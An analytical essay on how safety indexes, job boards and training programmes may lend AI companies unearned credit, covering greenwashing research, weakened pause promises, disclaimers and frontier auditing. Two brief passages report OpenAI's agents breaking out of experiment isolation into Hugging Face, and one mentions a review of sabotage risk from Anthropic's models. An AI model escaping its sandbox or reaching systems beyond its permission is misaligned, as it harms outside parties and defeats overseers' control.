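| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer | refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees |
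| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | no published policy on gifts from frontier companies' employees |

These rules may not cover money that arrives indirectly. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving. An organisation could refuse a cheque from an Anthropic employee and then accept a Coefficient grant that the same employee helped fund. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which is relevant to its reporting on the subject.

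A large unconditional donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer, gives the Future of Life Institute further protection. Part of it became an endowment, so the institute can operate without pleasing a new donor each year, and Buterin has no role in its decisions. The institute also leaves the grading to outside reviewers, whom it says it chose partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. Individual grades are confidential, which makes it harder for a company to pressure a particular reviewer but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a reviewer with ties to a company graded it generously.

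Individuals have taken precautions too. Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky moved to a role that he said gave him no authority over grants. Elizabeth Barnes made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any equity she held in OpenAI. She says OpenAI would not let her give the shares away directly, and that she could sell them only occasionally.

### Low grades for companies with close ties

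Several endorsers have been hard on companies to which they or their funders have ties. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking the AI industry to pause new research for six months, although Tallinn had invested in the industry, as Semafor reported. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and criticised it for "questionable military engagements". They also thought Anthropic's new safety framework, which Karnofsky had helped to write, weakened the company's earlier promises. Musk had paid for the institute's first grant programme, yet his company xAI got an F.

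SaferAI's main funder is also Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its ratings. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score more than once. Tallinn has served on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's undated biography, *Jaan Tallinn*. The center has nevertheless publicly declared that Anthropic is not safe.

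These cases make it unlikely that Anthropic's investors dictate what safety organisations publish. They are weaker evidence against a mild bias in Anthropic's favour, because a reviewer could give every company a low grade and still favour one of them slightly. Critical findings about OpenAI don't rule out that bias either, since someone with a stake in Anthropic might welcome them.

The ESG results give a rough idea of how much a mild bias could matter. The nine companies' scores in the July index have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a bias as large as the one Li and colleagues found would add about 0.14 points. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points, so it would still have come first without a bias of that size. Nobody knows whether AI ratings are biased at all or, if they are, whether the bias is larger or smaller than this.

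No published study shows that a financial or personal tie has changed an AI company's grade, a job listing or the choice of a fellowship mentor. The methods that revealed bias in ESG ratings would be hard to use here, because they require many companies and a tie that begins on a known date. Tallinn invested in Anthropic more than three years before the first AI Safety Index, so no earlier grades exist for comparison. The coming donations from Anthropic's staff may provide a better test. If some raters accept the money and others refuse it, researchers could compare how each group's grades for Anthropic change, but with so few raters they could detect only a large bias.

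## How companies can use praise to cover weak conduct

Even if an endorser is honest, the company it endorses can quote the praise and leave out the criticism. A company that came first in a ranking with a C+ could advertise its rank without mentioning the grade. Companies have good reason to do this because a reputation for responsibility seems to attract recruits and reduce penalties. Most research on this kind of behaviour concerns environmental claims.

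### When companies mislead

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines a greenwashing company as one that performs badly on the environment and speaks well of its performance. A polluter can become one by starting to advertise green credentials, and a clean company that already advertises them can become one by letting its conduct slip. In the second case the company doesn't have to say anything new, because people may go on relying on praise it earned years earlier.

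Delmas and Burbano blame weak regulation most. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Its rules covered claims about products, but no rule covered claims about a company's overall conduct. Campaigners and journalists could expose offenders, but could damage only their reputations.

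Some greenwashing is unintended. A marketing department may overstate a product's merits because the engineers never corrected its claims. Managers may also sincerely promise an improvement, since the praise is immediate and the cost comes later, then postpone it when they have to pay for it.

Greenwashing often consists of true statements. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines it as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes favourable facts about itself and withholds unfavourable ones. Royal Caribbean, for example, publicised its advanced wastewater systems, but had installed them on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. In an American government scheme, electricity companies could report the emissions they had saved through successful projects without reporting their total emissions. Participants reported reductions while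 their total emissions rose, and companies outside the scheme reduced theirs. An AI company does something similar if it publicises its best safety team's work and leaves out what the rest of the company is doing.

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured how selectively 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries disclosed their pollution between 2004 and 2007. They used estimates of which pollutants each company produced and how much damage each pollutant did. In their example, a railway produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. But those 22 cause only 51% of the damage, so the railway's score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published figures only for its worst pollutants would score below zero.

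Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A one standard deviation difference in environmental performance was associated with a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations in selective disclosure. Marquis and Toffel think this is because campaigners watch these companies more closely. The number of environmental groups in a company's home country made no difference overall, but the link between damage and openness was stronger in countries with more of these groups and in countries with more civil liberties. These figures come from a working version of the paper. The published *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), which has Zhou as a third author, reports the same main result.

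Selective disclosure was less common than the railway example might suggest. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange had an average score of -0.106 and the others -0.051, so both groups tended to disclose the pollutants that mattered most. A company that discloses nothing scores zero, as does one that discloses everything, but leaving out the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results.

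Nobody can calculate such a score for AI companies yet, because experts disagree on how much each danger should count. Stanford's transparency index for AI developers awards points for individual disclosures, so it is more like the railway's 81% score than its 51% score.

### How the threat of exposure can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell built a model to show how companies respond when activists punish greenwashing. In the model, a company has two projects, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. Investors know how often the company's projects turn out well. When the manager has to report, he or she may have learned how each project went, but investors can't tell what the manager knows. The manager wants investors to value the company as highly as possible, and can withhold results but can't lie.

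An activist investigates when the manager reports one success and says nothing about the other project. If the activist proves that the manager hid a failure, the company pays a penalty. The activist doesn't punish companies for failure itself or for reporting nothing.

The threat matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a failure nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of knowing each result. The expected penalty is either zero or $50 million, which could be a one-in-four chance of losing $200 million. The formulas in the model then give these values for the company, in millions of dollars, with the manager's best choice in bold:

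| Company | Expected penalty | Reports both results | Reports only the success | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (90% of projects succeed) | 0 | 100 | **182** | 164 |
| Trusted | 50 | 100 | 140 | **155** |
| Distrusted (20% of projects succeed) | 0 | 100 | **111** | 22 |
| Distrusted | 50 | **100** | 70 | 22 |

With no penalty, both managers report only the success. Investors in the trusted company then value the success at $100 million and the other project at $82 million. They would value the other project at $90 million if they were sure the manager knew nothing about it, but they allow for the chance of a hidden failure.

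The penalty makes the trusted company go silent. It loses little by saying nothing, because investors already expect its projects to succeed and think the manager may not know the results yet. But the same penalty makes the distrusted company more open, because investors would assume the worst if it said nothing. It admits the failure to get credit for the success.

Silence works for the trusted company only because its manager might plausibly not know the results. If the manager had a 90% chance of knowing each result, silence would be worth only about $95 million. If the penalty were also large enough to rule out half-truths, the company would report both results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a benefit in environmental management systems such as ISO 14001, which make ignorance a poor excuse. ISO 42001 might do the same for AI, since a company whose certified procedures require it to assess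 a risk can't easily claim it never looked.

Some evidence supports the model's prediction about distrusted companies. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment. The evidence that trusted companies go silent is thinner. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting the social programmes they were responsible for, partly for fear of looking self-serving.

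Anthropic has the best safety reputation of the frontier companies, so by this reasoning it would be the most likely to go quiet about safety if critics punished companies for boasting but not for saying little. The AI Safety Index reduces that risk because its reviewers also give low marks to companies that disclose little. A job board doesn't put this pressure on companies, because they can advertise safety roles there without disclosing any of their failures.

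### How AI companies cite outside checks

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page the company updated on 23 July 2026, lists independent organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Customers can learn from the list that outsiders had some access to the models, but not what they found. Giving outsiders this access is still a mildly reassuring signal by Spence's standard.

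Anthropic also describes its certifications, including ISO 42001, as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This overstates what the ISO 42001 certificate shows, because the auditors don't judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. A customer who takes the phrase at face value will give Anthropic unearned credit, even if the audit was done well.

For its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe any financial or governance ties to each outside evaluator, and to say whether the evaluator depended on them commercially. The answers let the index's reviewers count an outside evaluation and judge the evaluator's independence separately.

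The hub's sections on risk assessment and public reporting don't mention the AI Safety Index, although Anthropic had come first in it about two weeks earlier, with a C+, a grade that is hard to advertise. There also appears to be no documented case of an advertisement, lobbying paper or court filing in which a frontier company cites its place in the index, a job-board listing or a fellowship. Sales presentations and meetings with officials are usually private, so companies may do this more often than the public record shows.

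When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had a strong reason to include bad news, because investors can sue a company that misleads them by leaving out important risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

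A company can list many risks without being candid about them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

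If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic emphasises different things to different audiences. Amodei has said that the company's safety-first position reassures business customers, while investors may worry that safety will cost them money. Anthropic could tell each audience only true things and still give it a one-sided picture.

### The weakened promises to pause

The index's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still took the top three places, and Meta rose to fourth.

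All four had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. They had also made promises in their own safety frameworks. The institute's summary of the index doesn't list the changes one by one, but the frameworks show how the promises of the three leaders loosened:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
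|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models | 2026: separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
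| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready in time | 2025: may make its safeguards depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. The institute lists Meta among the companies that retreated, but doesn't specify in its summary what Meta changed.

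A common theme in the companies' explanations is that one company can't do much alone. Google DeepMind argued that its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies provided similar protection. OpenAI said it would first check that any adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the adjustment publicly. According to a summary by MarketNews, which reposted Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic's reasons were that the thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest safety requirements by itself.

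A company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. But that risk already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. Pausing was a distant prospect then, and by 2026 it could have cost the company a great deal. This fits Delmas and Burbano's account of managers who sincerely promise to bear a cost later and then put it off.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the status of the promise with Anthropic's valuation over time. The company was worth $4 billion early on, when the promise was in force, $183 billion in September 2025, when it still stood, and $380 billion when it was gone. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change. Anthropic was growing so fast that any later policy change would have coincided with a higher valuation.

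In return, Anthropic introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first report, Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risks its systems posed, given their abilities and its precautions. Outside review is useful, but a reviewer can only report a danger, whereas the old promise obliged the company to stop.

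On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the February revision as reflecting its "current understanding of AI" but doesn't mention that the revision weakened its promise to pause. This is selective disclosure by Lyon and Maxwell's definition. The case is mild because Anthropic published the new policy with a log of its revisions, and anyone could compare it with the old one.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI attracted attention by announcing, within days of each other, that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.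 Such an agreement might be the only kind that works, but a careless company could support it as easily as a careful one.

### Did the ranking provide cover?

Anthropic would probably have broken its promise even without a ranking to lead. It made the promise before the index existed, and kept it for more than a year after first coming top in December 2024. Meta also retreated, although it ranked sixth in December 2025 and so had no lead to use as cover. Competition and the rising cost of a pause explain the behaviour of all four companies better than the ranking does.

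A more plausible worry is that the index did little to penalise the retreat. Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, perhaps because of improvements elsewhere. The formula also limits how much a broken promise can lower a company's score. Safety frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains, so lowering Anthropic's grade there by two full letters would have reduced its overall score by 2.0 ÷ 6, or 0.33 points. Its score would have dropped from 2.66 to 2.33, still ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic would probably have lost first place only if the reviewers had failed its framework or had also marked it down in other domains.

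The index also drew attention to the retreat, which Axios put in its headline. Anthropic had published its new policy more than four months earlier, but the index put four companies' changes side by side, which made it harder to treat any one as an isolated revision.

The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse its change and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". A day later, Anthropic put into effect a version of its policy that still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors, but one day was too short for Anthropic to respond to the criticism.

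Internal records from before the policy change could show whether managers expected good safety grades to soften the reaction. To test whether that expectation was reasonable, researchers could tell business customers that a company had dropped a promise to pause, mention its first-place safety ranking to only half of them, and compare how much trust each group lost. A smaller loss among those who heard about the ranking would mean that it softened the reaction, even if nobody at the company had planned it.

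Researchers would need similar unranked companies to tell whether a ranked company would have kept its promise anyway. Amazon and Microsoft made the same promise in Seoul and aren't in the index, so they offer a rough comparison. But they have other large businesses and may face less pressure to win the AI race, so any difference could have a cause other than the ranking.

The best evidence that rankings help hold companies to their promises would be a promise that a company restored after losing marks, or records showing that managers decided against weakening one because of the likely grade. The public would rarely learn of such decisions, so it can count the promises that companies dropped while they were being ranked, but not those they kept because of the ranking.

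## Safeguards for organisations that list, rank or train

Endorsers can make their lists, grades and programmes harder to misread, though they can't make AI companies keep their promises. The right remedy depends on the problem. Clearer wording can help readers who mistake approval of a role for approval of the company, but it can't help a rater who has only the company's own account of its conduct.

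### Company warnings on job boards

80,000 Hours now warns about AI companies far more strongly than it did in 2024. In March 2026, staff wrote on its *OpenAI* page that they were concerned about the company's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. By November, its *Anthropic* page described the frontier companies' rush towards AI that improves itself as "gambling with our future". The page advised readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they had a confident case for the job's impact and had discussed that case with others.

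These warnings are on the companies' individual pages, so a visitor who only skims the list of organisations misses them and sees the same bland one-line description for all three leading companies. The warning on Anthropic's page is about frontier companies in general and doesn't mention Anthropic's weakened promise to pause. The page then links to three podcast interviews with Anthropic staff.

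80,000 Hours could add two sentences to every job card, one saying that it recommends the role and not the company, and one describing something the company has done. This would take little work if staff wrote the text once per company and displayed it on all of that company's cards, though someone would have to keep it up to date and the company might resent it. 80,000 Hours tells readers that people who work for a harmful organisation may "unintentionally signal support for harmful work", and a job board can send the same signal to many more people.

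### Do disclaimers change what readers think?

Much of the research on disclaimers comes from trademark disputes, where courts must decide whether a notice can stop shoppers from wrongly connecting two companies. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) describes some discouraging early results. In a 1986 study, 1,471 people looked at replica football jerseys, some with a label saying that the National Football League had not authorised them. About 59% of those who saw the label thought the maker had needed permission, compared with 58% of those who didn't. In a later study, doctors and pharmacists read a 12-page brochure with a footnote saying that two drug companies were not connected. They gave much the same answers as people whose footnote said the companies were connected, probably because few read it.

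Beebe and colleagues then tested whether websites could do better, asking 800 Americans in two experiments to imagine shopping online for a T-shirt. A fine-print disclaimer reduced confusion about who had made or authorised the shirt, but much remained. In the second experiment, confusion was 73% in the baseline group and 9% among participants who had to tick a box confirming that they had read and understood the disclaimer. A shorter, more prominent notice worked slightly less well than the fine print, which gave more information.

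A job board could put a similar box before the application link. Everyone who applied through the board would see it, but the larger group who only browse would not. Regular visitors might also learn to tick it without reading, as many people do with cookie notices.

Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising*, are much more pessimistic. They reviewed 18 experiments on government-mandated disclaimers and concluded that the disclaimers increased confusion in all of them. They also showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw a disclaimer required by Florida were more likely to recommend the dentist without credentials. They ran this experiment for a court case about the disclaimer and oppose such rules on principle, so their sweeping conclusion deserves some caution.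 They also cite an analysis in which warnings about dangerous products increased compliance by 15.7% on average. Still, their results make it more plausible that a badly written warning could backfire, as Elizabeth suspected in the dispute over OpenAI.

The exact wording matters too. *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) tested the notices that online personalities use when they earn commission on products they recommend. Many users did not understand short labels such as "affiliate link", and a sentence explaining the arrangement worked better. In an experiment reported in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025), 4,403 American adults saw different labels for fish oil and an invented supplement. Those who saw phrases such as "heart health" were more likely to believe that the product prevented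 or treated disease. "High impact" on a job card may likewise suggest more than the editor means.

Nobody appears to have tested disclaimers on a job board. A board could show one version of a card to 400 visitors and another to 400 others, then ask both groups whether the board endorses the company. A test of this size would usually detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who think it does.

### Splitting the board

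Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thought disclaimers would help only a little, proposed in 2024 that 80,000 Hours split its job board in two. One part would list only jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind. The other would list any job that might be useful, preferably without carrying the 80,000 Hours name. Readers who found OpenAI in the second part would see that 80,000 Hours had not endorsed the company, without having to read a caveat.

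80,000 Hours could send readers to a separate list of jobs at frontier companies. Its July 2026 changes are a partial precedent. When it stopped posting senior jobs in fields such as global health, it linked to three other job boards and worked with them so that the organisations it had supported would still have somewhere to advertise.

Cotton-Barratt's split would require staff to judge every employer, whereas 80,000 Hours prefers to judge roles. Dividing the board into recommended and merely useful roles would be easier, because staff already rate roles and visitors can choose to see only "highlighted" ones. One of the board's sorting options scores each vacancy like this:

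score = 1,000 × (staff rating + 1) ÷ (working days since posting)^1.8

Under this formula, a vacancy that has been up twice as long as another needs a "staff rating + 1" about 3.5 times as high to rank equally. Visitors therefore can't tell whether a job near the top is excellent or just new. Two labelled lists would show them which it is, but an excellent security job at a reckless company would belong among the recommended roles, so its card would still need a warning about the company.

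### When to remove a team or a company

In 2024 Conor Barnes, the job board's manager, said he would be more inclined to stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to be less focused on safety. Announcing such conditions in advance makes it harder for a board to excuse repeated disappointments and for a company to call a removal arbitrary.

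Neither trigger would have exposed the problems in OpenAI's superalignment team in time. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, less than a year later. The team kept its ambitious goal throughout, but according to Raemon it never got most of the computing power that OpenAI had promised. A board could add a trigger for companies that break a public promise of resources, though it would have to learn of the breach from current or former staff. The board would also need a different test for security teams, which have good reason not to publish their work.

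A job board that removes a company should also set conditions for relisting it. Raemon wanted OpenAI to make sacrifices that would be very unlikely if it were still exploiting safety-minded recruits, a standard close to Spence's test for a credible signal. An apology from Sam Altman or the announcement of another safety team would not have been enough, but Altman's departure would have made Raemon reconsider. The job board should still choose conditions that a company might realistically meet, or the company will have no reason to try.

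The main argument against delisting is that the company will still fill its jobs, perhaps with less careful people. 80,000 Hours points out that safety researchers at frontier companies may have better models, more computing power and more information than researchers elsewhere, and that some of these posts are hard to fill. Employees can also object to harmful decisions from the inside, though 80,000 Hours thinks this probably makes no difference in many cases. A job board that delists a company may also lose influence, because it has nothing left to withdraw and its contacts at the company have less reason to answer its questions.

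Delisting these companies would do less harm if their safety work did little good. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems unsolved. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this, saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, is useful for controlling models but has arguably also sped up the field. The argument is much weaker for security work, since protecting a dangerous model from thieves does little to make the next one more powerful.

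A job board can keep much of the benefit of these jobs by delisting individual teams instead of whole companies. If an alignment team lost its computing power, the board could drop that team's vacancies and still list the security jobs, and the company would know what to fix. Removing the whole company makes sense when its conduct makes all its job descriptions hard to trust, or when the credibility it gains from being listed outweighs the good its recruits can do.

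### A rewritten job card

Suppose Halden AI, an invented frontier company, wants to hire an engineer for its alignment team. The original card below borrows from a real *Opportunities Board* card that advertised an engineering job at Anthropic with the promise of "Direct high impact on an important cause".

| Part of the card | Original | Rewritten | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Halden AI (with logo): Research Engineer, Alignment | Research Engineer, Alignment, at Halden AI (no logo) | draws attention to the role before the brand |
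| Recommendation | "Handpicked" | "We recommend this role. We do not recommend Halden AI as a company." | states what the board is endorsing |
| Impact | "Direct high impact" | "Could help detect deceptive AI, if the team gets enough computing power" | explains what the benefit depends on |
| Company | "A leading AI company committed to safety" | "Builds frontier AI models. In May it released one before finishing the safety tests it had promised." | replaces praise with a fact about conduct |
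| Selection | nothing | "We list 12 of Halden's 300 vacancies." | shows that most of the company's jobs did not make the list |
| Evidence | nothing | "On 1 December 2026 we read the advert and the team's three papers. We have not confirmed its budget." | lets readers judge how much the board knows |
| Removal | nothing | "We will drop this team if it publishes no relevant safety research by December 2027, or if its goal shifts away from safety." | commits the board to a standard |
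| Application | "Apply" | "Apply", after ticking "I understand that this is not a recommendation of the company" | makes applicants acknowledge the caveat |

A commenter in the 2024 dispute suggested removing the logo and replacing OpenAI's name with "Harmful frontier AI Lab". Another found the new name too adversarial. The sentence about Halden's missed tests gives readers a better reason for concern than an insulting label would, and Halden can dispute it if it is wrong.

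The new card is longer and people will skim it, so the recommendation and the sentence about the company should also appear in the search results, which people see before opening the card. The evidence line would be embarrassing for a job board whose staff normally spend less than a minute on a familiar type of role, but they could spend longer. 80,000 Hours listed 95 roles at the three leading companies in November 2026, and reviewing them all for half an hour each would take about 48 hours.

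### Ranks, grades and how companies quote them

Rankings need different safeguards, because their readers usually see a company's position before they learn anything about the standard behind it.

| Fault | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A company looks safe because its rivals are worse | print an absolute pass mark beside each rank | the rater has to defend where it set the mark |
| Readers can't tell what counted most | publish the weights within each domain as well as between domains | companies can concentrate on the heaviest items |
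| A grade outlives the conduct behind it | date the evidence and mark a grade "under review" after a serious incident | staff have to follow the news between editions |
| A company quotes its rank and leaves out its grade | let companies use the rater's logo only beside the full grade | companies can still quote the rank without the logo |

A pass mark needs to be as prominent as the rank, since fund investors paid attention to Morningstar's globe ratings and ignored the more precise percentile in smaller type. The pass mark should also apply to each domain separately, so that openness can't make up for a poor plan to prevent catastrophe. Publishing the weights carries a risk, because companies' ESG scores improved cosmetically on criteria that a rater had weighted more heavily. A rater can limit this risk by giving the most weight to things that outsiders can test.

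In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced that OpenAI led in risk assessment, and in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute could have posted an "under review" notice to tell readers that the evidence behind the old grade was out of date, without needing new grades from seven reviewers.

A rater can't count on the courts to stop a company from quoting it. In 1983 the maker of Regina vacuum cleaners planned television commercials that quoted *Consumer Reports*, with a notice that the magazine did not endorse the company's products. Beebe and colleagues recount that a court blocked the commercials and an appeals court reversed the decision, partly to protect free speech. In 1987 the appeals court began to demand evidence that such notices reduce confusion. Even so, a company that accurately reports coming first in a public index would probably be within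 its rights. The rater can still publish terms asking companies that quote their rank to include the grade, the date and the number of companies ranked, and it can publicly correct those that don't.

### Better records from training programmes

Training programmes could prevent some unearned credit by publishing each placement's employer and type of work. A programme might report that five alumni joined one frontier company, three to work on alignment, one on security and one on pretraining. Readers would then know that one of the five was helping make models more capable. In a small cohort, these details could identify people, so programmes would need to combine several cohorts or ask alumni for permission.

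Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would show whether a programme changes where people work. The evaluation specialist who proposed this noted that applicants supplied their information for a selection decision, so programmes would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use it for research. Future application forms could include a consent box. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. At that rate, surveying 300 people just above the cutoff and 300 just below it would cost $30,000, whereas funders have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programmes.

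### Laws on ratings, labels and endorsements

European and American law already requires some of these safeguards in other fields, but little of it reaches an AI safety non-profit.

Since July 2026, the EU's Regulation 2024/3005 has required ESG raters to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, publish their methods and disclose the weights they use to combine environmental, social and governance scores. They must also explain whether a rating measures risks to the company or the company's effects on the world, which many readers would want to know when an oil company is rated AAA. A rater based outside the EU generally falls under the regulation only if it supplies European clients through a subscription or contract. The Future of Life Institute is very probably exempt because it is an American non-profit that publishes its index for free.

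Directive 2024/825, the law on green claims that gave B Lab a reason to tighten its standards, has applied since September 2026. It forbids companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless the label was created by a public authority or is backed by a certification scheme with public rules, independent checks and a way to withdraw the label from companies that break the rules. It also forbids companies from making an environmental claim about their whole business when the claim is true of only one part. An AI company makes a similar mistake when it presents one good safety team as proof that the whole company is careful.

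The directive regulates companies' marketing to consumers, so it doesn't cover a job board's advice or a grade on a rater's website. It might apply if a rater turned its grade into a badge and an AI company used that badge to sell chatbot subscriptions in Europe. Even then, a court would have to decide whether AI safety was one of the "social characteristics" the directive covers.

The US Federal Trade Commission publishes guides explaining how it applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. Advertisers must disclose payments and other connections that would affect how people judge an endorsement. If an advertiser cites an organisation's approval, the organisation must have reached it by a process that fairly reflects its collective judgement. In its guides on environmental claims, the commission also warns that a seal can suggest broad approval unless the advertiser makes clear what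 the seal covers.

These principles could apply to an AI company that advertised its place in a safety index. However, the commission has little authority over genuine charities, and a listing that a non-profit publishes independently isn't the company's advertisement. The commission can act against certifiers run as businesses. In 2014 TRUSTe, by then a for-profit company, settled charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks of websites displaying its seal. Even clear rules need enforcing, as Mathur and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the affiliate marketing content they studied on YouTube and Pinterest disclosed the arrangement.

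### What auditors could learn from inside a company

A rater who works from public documents can't describe what those documents leave out, however well it words its grades. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing organisation AVERI, proposes giving independent auditors secure access to companies' unpublished records, systems and staff. The auditors would check companies' safety claims, compare their practices with relevant standards and publish a summary. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, with very rough estimates of cost:

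| Level | What auditors would examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | one system and some internal information about it, usually over a few weeks | practices that differ from company documents, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | several systems, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews, over months | problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
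| 3, high | any system or decision, with monitoring over several years | extremely sophisticated deception | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | tamper-evident records and computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | completely new methods of evasion | several million dollars a year |

METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first audits at level 1. *Frontier AI Auditing* expected level 2 to become achievable by mid-2026 and levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027.

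At level 2, auditors could repeat some of a company's safety tests and check whether managers followed its rules before a release. They could also examine the company's protection against theft, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not judge. If a company has disclosed too little, auditors can ask for the missing records and count a refusal without good reason against it. Auditors who examined how OpenAI isolated its experiments might have spotted the weakness that let its agents reach Hugging Face, but a level 1 audit of a single product could easily have missed it.

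*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, a company might protect its public chatbot well but leave its most powerful internal model exposed to theft. Readers of a job board make the same mistake when they judge a company by one good team. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore look at the whole organisation and state the assumptions behind their conclusions. Those conclusions would lapse when an important assumption no longer held, for example after the company changed its model or safeguards.

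To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. At the lower levels, companies could still choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat. The proposal acknowledges this danger, calls for urgent work on alternatives and requires audits to be funded from another source at level 3. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that could carry out audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and so could benefit from demand for audits.

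An audit could also create unearned credit. At level 1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, but the public may hear only that the company passed. Companies may also get to fix problems before the results come out, which is good for safety but means that readers will see a better picture than the auditors first found. Every published result should therefore state the audit's level and what the auditors did not examine.

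Auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million at level 1 and at least $9 million at level 2. The Future of Life Institute spent $46 million in 2025, so money may be less of an obstacle than getting companies to agree. A rater could encourage them by giving top marks only for claims that an auditor has checked.
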